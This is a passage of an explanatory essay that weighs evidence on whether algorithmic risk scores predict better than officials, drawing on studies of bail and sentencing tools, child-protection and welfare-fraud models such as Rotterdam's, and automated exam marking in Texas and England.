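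Keeping a person in charge does not satisfy these critics either. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found no sign that arbitrary choices between models determined applicants' results, but it says this addresses only one of the failures that Wang and colleagues describe.

### If every prediction came true

Some of these objections depend on facts that could change, but others would apply even to a tool that always predicted the recorded outcome correctly.

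| Objection | Against a tool that never errs |
|---|---|
| Outcomes are hard to predict, training data do not match, error rates differ between groups | Fails, because there are no errors |
| People cannot contest their scores | Mostly fails, though they may still want reasons |
| People game the score | Partly holds: false answers would no longer work, but people could change their conduct to suit the tool |
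| The recorded outcome is a poor stand-in | Holds until the agency records something better |
| A forecast does not show what would help | Holds until trials show what works, and for whom |
| Tools ration help and police the poor | Holds while help is scarce and mainly the poor are scored |
| People should be able to affect their own fate | Holds |

Even a perfect record would not prove that a tool was harmless. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* points out that seemingly accurate predictions of unemployment can be self-fulfilling. If an office refuses training to everyone its model predicts will stay unemployed, and they stay unemployed because they lack training, the model will look flawless in the office's records.

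In Taylor's example, a perfect model would have identified exactly the 200 students who were going to miss their A. They could no longer say that they had been judged by other people's results, since the prediction would have been right about each of them. But they would still have lost the grade without sitting the exam. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a grade is only a report of what a student would have achieved or something the student must be allowed to earn. People disagree in much the same way about whether a court may detain a defendant for a crime he is certain to commit but has not yet committed.

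## Do scores predict better than the officials?

The risk tools that criminal courts use predict better than chance, but not by a wide margin. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six tools used before trial, whose AUCs ran from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) collected 36 studies of almost 600,000 people. In the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no author who had helped develop the tool, AUCs ran from 0.57 to 0.75.

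Although the ranges are similar, Desmarais and colleagues call their results typically good to excellent, while Fazel and colleagues call theirs poor to moderate. Published labels for AUCs are inconsistent, as Fazel and colleagues point out, so the numbers are a better guide.

### What an AUC of 0.7 means for a defendant

When one defendant will reoffend and another will not, a tool with an AUC of 0.7 gives the first a higher score about 70% of the time. But a judge wants to know how likely a single defendant is to reoffend, which the AUC does not measure.

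How often a tool's flags are correct depends on the base rate and the threshold as well as the AUC. In a hypothetical court, 300 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend, and the scores of those who would and those who would not form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.7 and a threshold halfway between the two averages, the tool flags about 442 people, of whom 193 (44%) would reoffend. Of the 558 it does not flag, 107 (19%) would. Flagged defendants are therefore more than twice as likely to reoffend as unflagged ones, but most of them would not reoffend.

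A judge who reads a score as a probability also needs the tool to be calibrated, but only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported calibration. Both tested Static-99, a tool for sex offenders. In the larger study, it predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the smaller one, the ratio was 1.3, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out good calibration. Research on patients leaving forensic psychiatric hospitals has the same gap. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* covers 50 studies, of which 41 reported only the AUC.

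Calibration can also worsen after the assessment. Someone who has stayed out of trouble for two years is usually a lower risk than on the day of sentencing, but a score calculated once does not change. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* presents a tool that takes this time into account, and reports that models that ignore it become significantly inaccurate unless they are recalibrated. The tool's developers carried out the tests themselves.

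Developers' tests of their own tools deserve some caution. Fazel and colleagues found that tools tended to look better in small studies and in studies that their developers had co-written. The only eligible studies they found of OASys, the system used by probation officers in England and Wales, came from its developers, although these covered nearly 290,000 people. But the reviewers also rated 14 of the 16 larger independent studies as having a high risk of bias.

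### The outcomes that nobody sees

Whether an AUC of 0.7 is impressive depends on how well judges predict. To compare a classifier with judges, researchers need the judges' predictions, but courts record only their decisions. A judge may send a man to prison to punish him, regardless of whether she expects him to reoffend. Bail decisions allow a fairer comparison because punishment is not supposed to affect them.

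Even then, a good judge can look careless because the files record only how released defendants behaved, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a strict judge handles 1,000 defendants who look much the same on paper and detains half of them, many because of something she noticed in court.

| | Defendants | Would reoffend if released | What the files show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 500 | 100 (20%) | 100 reoffended |
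| Detained | 500 | 250 (50%) | Nothing |

The judge detained 500 defendants, the riskier half of those with the same record. A researcher with only the files might assume that they were as risky as the half she released, and would then wrongly conclude that she had jailed people with a 20% risk for no good reason.

Stevenson and Doleac had to rely on a similar assumption in a 2024 study of a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. They simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed its recommendations to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, sentences in the simulation were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. If the judges had good unrecorded reasons for imprisoning some low-scoring offenders, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation showed.

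Researchers can get round the problem in courts that assign cases to judges almost at random. For example, a lenient judge in the same court might receive another 1,000 defendants from the same pool and release 800, of whom 220 reoffend. The files show what happened to all 800. A researcher can have a model pick the 300 it rates riskiest and treat them as if the court had detained them too, which leaves 500 released, the same number as under the strict judge. If only 80 of these 500 reoffended, compared with 100 of the 500 the strict judge released, the model chose better than she did, and the researcher did not have to guess what any detained person would have done.

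The method cannot show what would have happened if the 200 people whom even the lenient judge detained had been released, so researchers still have to make assumptions about them.

### Bail in New York

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges in this way to study bail decisions in New York. Courts there assigned cases randomly to judges who differed in leniency, and the law let judges consider only how a defendant would behave before trial. The researchers trained a boosted-tree model on the recorded facts. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they simulated results under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen in them.

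If the courts had jailed the same share of defendants but let the model choose which ones, crime, which here mainly means failing to appear in court, would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, they could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. A court could get part of each gain, but not both in full. Both figures come from simulations, and a real court might not follow the model's choices.

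The gains were possible because the judges were poor at singling out the riskiest defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. The additional people whom stricter judges jailed came from all levels of risk, although those judges could have started with the riskiest.

Judges erred partly because they gave too much weight to the current charge, as Sunstein noted when he used this study to argue for algorithms. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, without using data on how defendants later behaved. Even this model would have reduced crime more than the judges did. The clinical psychologists in the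 earlier research likewise did worse than models of their own judgements.

A judge might reply that some of these decisions reflected her priorities. If she worries more about violence than about missed court dates, she may detain someone whose overall risk is modest without making a prediction error. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a statistical test for systematic mistakes that makes weaker assumptions about what judges want. Roughly, it detects decisions that no consistent trade-off between detention and misconduct could explain. For example, neither strictness nor leniency would explain why a judge regularly released one group of defendants with a 60% risk and detained another with a 30% risk.

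Using the same New York data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that letting a model decide where these mistakes occur gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Letting it make all the decisions was not clearly better, because the comparison depended on how bad one thinks detention is relative to misconduct. The results therefore support handing selected cases to a model, as in learning to defer, more than removing judges' discretion altogether.

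Both analyses used models that researchers had built, and the simpler tools used in courts may not do as well. Newer technology may not either. In the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge's decisions with either the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations or those of a large language model led to worse classification. The assessment's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions, so its worse result may be due as much to the local threshold as to the scores. The language-model test dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

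### Amateurs against the tools

Researchers can avoid the missing outcomes by asking people to predict the behaviour of defendants whose later records are known. In 2018 Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 Broward County, Florida, defendants in short descriptions. Each gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, and the commercial tool COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

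Dressel and Farid told participants after every answer whether they were right, which may have helped these untrained members of the public nearly match COMPAS and so made it harder to see why a court should buy it. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people and randomly chose who would receive this feedback. They also added three sets of cases in which reoffending was less common. The table shows the share of correct predictions in the original cases and in a set from the same county where the outcome was a new arrest for a violent crime. The last row, calculated from the base rates, gives the score for predicting that nobody will be rearrested.

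| | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | New violent arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Researchers' logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Always predicting no arrest | 52% | 89% |

Feedback made little difference in the original cases, where about half the defendants were rearrested and a rough guess at the base rate was enough. It mattered much more for violent arrests, of which there were only about 110 per 1,000 predictions. At 60% accuracy, about 400 of those predictions are wrong. Even if all 110 or so arrests were missed, at least 290 of the errors would be false alarms. Participants made these mistakes even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate.

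Experience corrected the participants' predictions, although being told the number had not. People who predict violence and keep finding out that they were wrong learn to expect it less often, and Lin and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the 50 cases. (The figures with feedback come from each person's last 10 cases, after most of this learning.) Judges have much less opportunity to learn this way. They may wait months to find out what a released defendant did, if they hear at all, and they never learn what a detained defendant would have done.

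In the table, COMPAS predicts violence no better than a rule that always predicts no arrest. When the outcome is rare, a more useful test is how well a method ranks offenders by risk. For two other sets of cases, Lin and colleagues measured what share of the actual reoffenders were in the half of offenders that each method rated riskiest. Picking half the offenders at random would find 50% of them.

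| Who ranked the offenders | Southwestern state (base rate 9%) | Midwestern state (base rate 29%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Researchers' logistic regression | 80% | 66% |

The participants in this comparison knew 15 facts about each offender, including details of work and drinking. When they had only the original five facts, they generally ranked offenders about as well as the tools did. The ten extra facts improved the regression's ranking but barely improved the participants' ranking. This fits Dawes's view that people are bad at combining information.

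The participants were not judges, and every fact they were given was consistent and relevant to risk. A judge also reads police reports and victims' statements and watches the defendant, and some of this will mislead her. Lin and colleagues expected noisy information to favour the tools further, but they did not include any in their experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in other laboratory studies people sometimes matched the tools and sometimes did worse.

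### What judges know that the files do not

The people in these experiments had only recorded information, whereas officials are most likely to have an advantage when they know something that isn't in the records. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives some idea of how often such information affects decisions in Harris County, Texas. The researchers looked for simple rules that would reproduce each judge's decisions. Depending on the judge, between 2% and 33% of cases did not fit.

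They then read hearing records and other court forms for a sample of these exceptions. Every exception in the sample had one of three explanations: a mistake in the data or a form, charges outside the county that the dataset lacked, or a detail the judge had mentioned but the structured data omitted. A tool working from the same data could easily have made errors in these cases. A judge who knows a defendant has another charge pending in the next county has good reason to distrust a score that leaves it out.

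Exceptions like these do not prove that judges predict better, because a detail can affect a decision even if it has little to do with risk. Most of the decisions in Harris County also followed simple patterns. In an older experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a rule with two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants, although judges say they consider many more factors when they set bail.

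More direct evidence comes from cases where judges override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. A minority did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. The sample had only 62 judges, so the minority was small, but the result suggests that some officials have useful knowledge that doesn't show up in an average over all judges.

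### Child protection, welfare and education

The dispute over the Illinois child-protection tool shows how hard it is to judge a tool from its failures. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*, the $366,000 program was central to reforms that the director of the state's child welfare department had promised after a series of child deaths. Two Florida organizations, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner Mindshare Technology, used the department's files to score each child reported to its hotline from 1 to 100.

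According to Project Milk Carton, the system estimated that more than 4,100 children had at least a 90% chance of death or serious harm, including 369 children under nine whose chance it put at 100%. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) reports that these alerts overwhelmed caseworkers and that the system failed to predict the deaths of children the agency had already investigated several times. Beverly Walker, the director who ended the program, said it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

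Eckerd objected that the 4,100 cases were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 it had analysed over two years (Eckerd's *Response Chicago Tribune story*). This reasonably answers the charge of flagging too many children, because an agency may well be able to review 3% of its cases. The small share does not explain the probabilities, but a badly calibrated tool may still rank children well. A few notorious deaths cannot show that the ranking was bad, since even a good tool will miss some.

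To find out, the department would have had to follow both flagged and unflagged children and compare the tool's ranking with one by its caseworkers. Problems with its records may have made both rankings less accurate. Associated Press (2017) reported that the department wanted to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and was considering a change in the law so that it could keep records of past unproven allegations.

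Benefit offices are better placed to run a fair comparison, because a claim is already right or wrong when the model scores it. Staff can check any claim, including those nobody suspects, so the outcomes need not be missing. An office could ask experienced officials to choose 150 claims out of 1,000, have the model choose 150 from the same files, and then check both lists without telling the reviewers which list each claim came from. DWP compared its advances model with random selection, which does not show whether the model chooses better than officials.

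In education, the task itself may limit how accurate any prediction can be. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) report in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that predictions of how people's lives will turn out can be surprisingly inaccurate, whether experts or algorithms make them. They interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study to find out why. If a pupil leaves school because of something that happens next spring, neither her teacher nor a model can find it in this autumn's records.

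Dawes's small comparison of a formula with the admissions committee at Oregon is more direct evidence, but it covered only students good enough to get in. A school considering a dropout model needs to know whether the model would find pupils whom their teachers would miss. Nevada's switch to a commercial score doesn't show this, because the score replaced a count of low-income pupils, not teachers' judgements about individual children. A school could find out by asking teachers in September to name the pupils they were most worried about, then comparing their list with the model's once it was clear who had left.

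## Does the recorded outcome stand for the thing that matters?

Studies that compare officials with a tool usually check both against recorded outcomes. If a released defendant burgles a house and nobody catches him, the records show no rearrest. The study then counts an official who predicted that he would reoffend as wrong, and a tool that gave him a low risk score as right. A classifier trained on rearrests can predict rearrests very well but reoffending poorly.

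### Learning the policing

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants in each of two neighbourhoods. In both, 40% of defendants under 25 and 20% of older defendants commit a new offence within two years. The police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest 60% of those who reoffend there, compared with 30% in the other.

| Age | Defendants in each neighbourhood | Reoffend | Rearrests, heavy policing | Rearrests, light policing |
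|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 500 | 200 (40%) | 120 (24%) | 60 (12%) |
| 25 or older | 500 | 100 (20%) | 60 (12%) | 30 (6%) |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 180 (18%) | 90 (9%) |

A model fitted to the rearrests gives people in the heavily policed neighbourhood twice the risk scores of people in the other, although both groups offend equally often. An older defendant in the heavily policed neighbourhood gets 12%, the same as a defendant under 25 in the other who is twice as likely to reoffend. Testing the model on held-back cases won't reveal the problem, because they come from the same files, and by that test the model is perfectly calibrated. Leaving out the address may not help much either, because heavy policing also gives people longer arrest records, which the model can use instead.

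If we ignore wrongful arrests,

chance of rearrest = chance of reoffending × chance of arrest after reoffending

If the last term, the chance of arrest, were the same for everyone, the model would understate crime but still rank defendants correctly. The ranking goes wrong when that chance varies with facts the model can use. A researcher who knew both arrest rates could correct the distortion, since 180 ÷ 0.6 and 90 ÷ 0.3 both give 300. Court files don't contain those rates, because nobody records the crimes that the police miss.

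Failure to appear in court is a more reliable measure than rearrest. The court sets the date and its staff note who turns up, so the record doesn't depend on where the police patrol. But it doesn't distinguish a defendant who fled the state from one who missed a bus. The Public Safety Assessment scores missed court dates and new arrests separately, so a judge can trust one score more than the other. Unequal policing is also less of a problem for the New York bail study than it would be for a study of rearrests, because the bail study mainly measured missed court dates. But a judge worried about violence learns little from an accurate prediction of whether a defendant will come to court.

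### Reports and removals in child protection

Child protection agencies cannot directly observe whether a child will be maltreated. Moon, Saxena and colleagues note in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) that developers use stand-ins, such as a new report to the agency or a foster placement within two years. A new report requires only that somebody calls, and a family in regular contact with teachers and clinic staff will probably attract more calls than an equally dangerous family that few outsiders meet. Placement is more serious, but it depends on decisions by the agency and a judge, so a model that predicts placement is partly predicting what officials will do.

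One way to test a stand-in is to compare the scores with an event the agency doesn't control. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the Allegheny tool, and her colleagues compared one model's risk scores with children's later hospital and emergency visits. Moon and colleagues object that the agency would probably have intervened in the families with high scores. Effective intervention would prevent injuries and make a good tool look worse, while closer supervision might send more children to a doctor and make the tool look better.

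Moon and colleagues also tested the information that goes into such models, working with an agency in the American Midwest that helps parents get their children back. They used two common risk assessments. Parents complete one, about their attitudes to raising children, and caseworkers complete the other, about how the family functions. The researchers trained classifiers on the answers to predict whether a child would return to the birth parents. The best model that used only these assessments was right in 86.4% of test cases, but it identified 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not return. Another model reached the same accuracy by predicting that every child would return.

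A model based on topics in the caseworkers' notes identified 35.7% of the children who did not return, but it was right less often overall. Moon and colleagues conclude that agencies should move away from using risk assessments as data for algorithms, and that researchers should use casenotes to understand cases instead of predicting their outcomes.

That is a lot to conclude from so few families. The published rates imply that the best assessment model was tested on 44 cases and identified one of the six in which the child did not return. Identifying one more would have doubled its success rate. The researchers also used a fixed threshold of 50% and chose not to report AUCs, so the models may have ranked families better than these figures suggest. Moreover, caseworkers and a court decide whether a child returns, so an assessment that fails to predict their decision might still predict maltreatment.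 The study gives agencies good reason to test these two assessments before building a tool on them, but it doesn't show that prediction in child protection must fail.

Agencies collected the data for another purpose, which is part of the difficulty. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) explains that risk assessments were meant to help workers make decisions and record their findings consistently. Algorithms now use two decades of these records, which are probably incomplete. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) found that several models include the severity of past abuse, although there is little or no sign that it predicts whether abuse will recur. Caseworkers still have good reason to care about severity, since a second broken arm is much worse than a second missed meal. A model that counts every new report equally cannot reflect this difference.

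### Rotterdam's welfare model

A benefit agency's files show only the errors that investigators found among the people they chose to investigate. With help from the consulting firm Accenture, Rotterdam used such files to build a model that scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some only had to send in documents, while others received home visits, at which investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes.

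Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, 2023), a reconstruction for the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports. The model used boosting, with 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, and Rotterdam trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023). The city had chosen some people for these investigations at random and some because of anonymous tips. Others came from themed checks on a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, or from the model's own earlier selections.

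About half of the people in the training data were labelled "yes fraud", compared with around 21% of those the city had picked at random. This alone would mainly make the scores too high, which matters little if the city only uses them to rank people. A more serious problem is that different groups may have entered the data by different routes. Braun and colleagues imagine that tips uncover more fraud than themed checks and more often concern women. Suppose 20% of both men and women have broken a rule. The city checks 500 men at random and finds 100 who have. It checks 500 women after tips and finds 250, because the informants often knew something. A model fitted to these files will give women two and a half times the risk of men, although the whole difference comes from the tips.

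The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative data set of the same size would have included about 880. Age was still by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. With so few young people in the data, chance could easily have shaped what the model learned about them.

The label also covered more than fraud. Welfare recipients have to report changes in their finances and living situation, and the city told the journalists that it wanted to discover unreported changes quickly and correct the benefit. An honest oversight could therefore get the same label as a deliberate lie. A yes-or-no label also leaves out the amount of money involved. A claim with a 90% chance of a €20 error ranks above one with a 30% chance of a €3,000 error, although the expected errors are €18 and €900.

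To find out what raised a score, Braun and colleagues copied the training data, changed one characteristic for everybody and ran the model again. The city had refused to release these data but accidentally left them in the code of a file it sent the journalists. People were about 2.2 times as likely to score in the top tenth when their Dutch was set to poor rather than good, and 1.25 times as likely when their gender was set to female rather than male. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score in the top tenth as a single Dutch man. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) adds that the inputs included the length of a person's last relationship, whether the person played sport, and caseworkers' opinions of the person's ability to influence others.

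These experiments show what raised a score, but not whether the increase was justified. The city did not give the journalists the fraud labels, so they could not check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. Even with the labels, they would have needed to know which cases came from the random sample.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that found something, the model raised that share from about 21% to about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a graph of the model's performance, called it "essentially random guessing". Her description seems slightly too harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain is small for a model that used 315 facts about each person's life.

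Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. PS News reports that government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data could lead to biased results. The city told Braun and colleagues that its own tests had also found bias, and that it had changed the inputs four times before giving up. It accepted their overall findings and said it was working on a new version. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes that city's attempt to build its own model.

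### What a random sample can fix

Rotterdam checked some claims at random, which could have helped it avoid this distortion, but it mixed those checks with all the others. If an office picks claims at random and checks every one it picks, tips and themed checks don't affect who is in the sample. The office can fit a model to these cases, or fit it to its other past cases and keep the random ones for testing.

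Weights can also correct for unequal selection. If a themed check covered half of the young men in a district and random checks covered a twentieth of everybody else, each young man in the files is counted as two people and each of the others as 20. This doesn't work for cases that began with a tip, because nobody knows how likely a given person was to be reported.

Random checks are expensive, and most find nothing wrong. If 21% of claims are wrong, checking 1,000 at random finds about 210 of them and puts about 790 people with correct claims through a check. That is easier to defend when the check covers documents than when it involves searching someone's laundry. The sample estimates the overall error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, but only about 70 of the 1,000 people would be under 27, and the estimate for them could be off by 10 points. An office that wants to know about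 young claimants needs to check more of them than a random sample would include, then weight the results to correct for this.

Selecting cases at random does not help if investigators overlook errors or record honest mistakes as fraud. Likewise, DWP's random control group is informative only as far as staff can recognise a fraudulent request.

### When the recorded outcome is a human mark

Automated essay marking largely avoids the problem, because the developer wants the model to reproduce the recorded outcome, which is the mark a human would give. People mark a sample of answers, and the developer trains the model on some of them and tests it on others. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that for STAAR, the standardised tests in Texas schools, the state education agency used 3,000 responses that had been through two rounds of human scoring.

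Williamson (2026) explains how marking engines differ in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English regulator Ofqual. Older engines rely on features chosen by their designers, so an expert can trace how they reached a mark. Neural networks find their own features, and somebody has to investigate whether these have anything to do with good writing. An engine based on a large language model may give the same answer different marks on different runs.

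Developers measure success by how often the engine and human markers agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two markers who both pass nearly everyone will agree most of the time by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here is what 91% agreement is worth on a pass-or-fail question:

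| Pass rate, for both engine and markers | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 91% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.82 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.05 |

When there are more than two possible marks, researchers often use a version of this measure that counts a two-mark difference four times as heavily as a one-mark difference. They then compare the result with the agreement between two human markers, which is never perfect either. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a professional body that promotes technology in assessment, cites an unnamed project with over 91% agreement across tens of thousands of responses. The project's engine passed answers to a person when its confidence was low. The association does not say how the marks were distributed or how often two people agreed, so the figure is hard to judge.

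### Texas

Texas began using its automated scoring engine in December 2023. According to the Texas Education Agency, the engine scores written answers first, then human scorers mark at least 25% of them, and the state uses those marks to monitor the engine. Computers alone score the other roughly three-quarters. The Texas Tribune reports that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. A redesign of the test had added many more written questions, and officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15–20 million a year.

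Some school districts distrust the machine scores. Dallas asked the state to rescore thousands of tests, and about a third of the scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Districts have good reason to submit the tests that look most underscored, so this doesn't mean that a third of all machine scores are too low. A second human marker would also have changed some of the scores. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing and has testified for the state, says critics wrongly imagine officials "casually throwing student responses into ChatGPT".

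In September 2026, rescoring raised the official ratings of nine Texas schools and five districts. An agency spokesperson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that the scoring engine had scored none of the changed answers. They were brief typed responses, such as a number or a phrase, and the engine scores longer ones.

Classifiers have probably gone so far in replacing human markers because their errors are comparatively easy to find. The agency can quickly have any script marked again, by as many people as it will pay for, whereas a court cannot find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Temporary scorers also follow a written marking guide, so they have less room than a judge to use unrecorded information, and a school can still appeal after seeing a mark. The savings are large because people would otherwise have to read every script.

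### What agreement leaves unmeasured

Williamson warns that an engine can agree with human markers without measuring what the exam is meant to test. If good essays tend to be long, an engine that rewards length will agree with markers quite well until pupils notice and start to pad their work. If markers undervalue an unusual but excellent argument, an engine trained on their marks will repeat the mistake in every school that uses it. Much of the research also concerns pieces of about 300 words, scored for writing quality rather than content, so good results there are weak evidence that an engine can mark a history essay.

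With fewer human markers, fewer people may know how to mark, which would leave the agency less able to notice such faults. The agency's human re-marking helps with the other three-quarters of scripts only if staff spot a pattern and correct the engine.

England has a stricter rule. Ofqual (2024) told exam boards in September 2023 that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work, partly because its rules require human judgement and partly because AI may be biased, inaccurate or lack transparency. In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for checking marks and training markers but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". When it updated its policy in July, it said that its "regulatory approach remains the same" (notice reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

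Ofqual has some concerns that better agreement would not resolve. Its head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also said appeals would be hard to run if AI had been the primary marker, since students can now ask for a second human review.

The rule lets chatbots assist with marking, and this has caused a dispute over coursework, which teachers mark themselves. Guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which advises schools on exams and coursework, lets teachers use tools such as ChatGPT to help, but never as the sole or primary marker. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports that Will Van Reyk, of St Paul's School in London, called the policy preposterous because nobody has shown that general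 chatbots mark fairly. His objection is strong, because Texas at least tested its engine against human marks on its own questions, while a teacher may use any chatbot on any coursework.

### Aims that no outcome records

Even an accurate record of every crime would leave out retribution and deterrence, which judges may also weigh at sentencing. A company director who has committed a large fraud and can never run a company again may be very unlikely to reoffend. A judge might still send him to prison to deter other directors, and his file will not show whether it deterred them.

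Sometimes the aims conflict directly. Risk scales often add points for youth, as the Public Safety Assessment does, because young people are rearrested more often. But many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same act. Suppose a sentencing tool gives a 19-year-old a 50% chance of rearrest, and the judge gives him probation. She may believe his real risk is only 20%, or she may accept the 50% and think prison would be undeserved. The file looks the same either way, and a researcher who counts every departure from the score as a mistake won't distinguish between the two reasons.

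Supporters of discretion could abuse this argument, since an unstated aim can excuse almost any bad decision. A court could limit the abuse by asking judges to record their own estimate of the risk before explaining the sentence. After a few hundred cases, researchers could check whether the judges or the tool better predicted rearrests among the people who stayed free. If a judge agrees with the tool about the risk and still chooses probation, lawyers can challenge her reasons on appeal, but they cannot use rearrest figures to prove her wrong.

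## Do officials decide better when they see a score?

A tool that predicts better than officials may still not improve their decisions, because they can ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first to test this in a working court by randomly varying whether the judge saw a risk score.

### Two trials of bail decisions

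In a Dane County trial, one judge decided 1,891 cases. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's scores and its recommendation, either cash bail or release on a signature, only in even-numbered cases. A later trial in four Utah counties covers 9,855 cases, which judges decided from paper files. The researchers randomised by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group.

This table, calculated from figures that Ben-Michael and colleagues and Imai and colleagues published, compares the judges' decisions with what the tool recommended.

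| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge released when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool did not recommend release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |

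In Wisconsin, the judge agreed with the tool's recommendation about 70% of the time without having seen it. Agreement was about 6 percentage points higher when the judge saw the score, and only that rise can be due to the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's report that the recommendations were followed about 70% of the time therefore doesn't show that the score had much influence. The judge required bail more often when the tool recommended it and less often when it didn't, and the two changes almost cancelled out.

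Using interim data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in unnecessary cash bail or wrongful releases, whether they looked at missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. They also found no significant change when they looked at men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately.

Following the tool's recommendations in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than this judge's decisions did, with no clear reduction in wrongful releases. Whether the judge did better overall depends on the relative harm of these two errors. For violent arrests, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. For missed court dates, it has to be at least 1.63 times as bad. Below these ratios the comparison is inconclusive, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no ratio between 0.01 and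 100 at which the data favoured letting the tool decide.

They also looked for cases in which seeing the recommendation would help the judge. For new arrests, they found that it helped only when the risk scores were fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. Showing the recommendation only in those cases would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

This null result is evidence against both blind deference and large gains in accuracy. The judge still rejected a quarter of the tool's recommendations, which a judge who deferred blindly would not have done. If the tool only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18, so the error rate would have fallen by less than 6 points even if every change had been right. But a trial of this size could easily miss an improvement of a point or two, and results from one judge who already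 did better than the tool are weak evidence about judges who do worse.

In Utah, the same instrument made decisions more lenient, the opposite of its effect in Dane County. Dane County's recommendations were stricter than its judge's decisions, but Utah's were far more lenient than its judges' decisions. Utah's judges required cash bail in most cases where the tool recommended release. These cash bail decisions made up 52.7% of all cases when judges did not see the score and 46.1% when they did. The counties differ because of their judges and the local tables that turn scores into recommendations.

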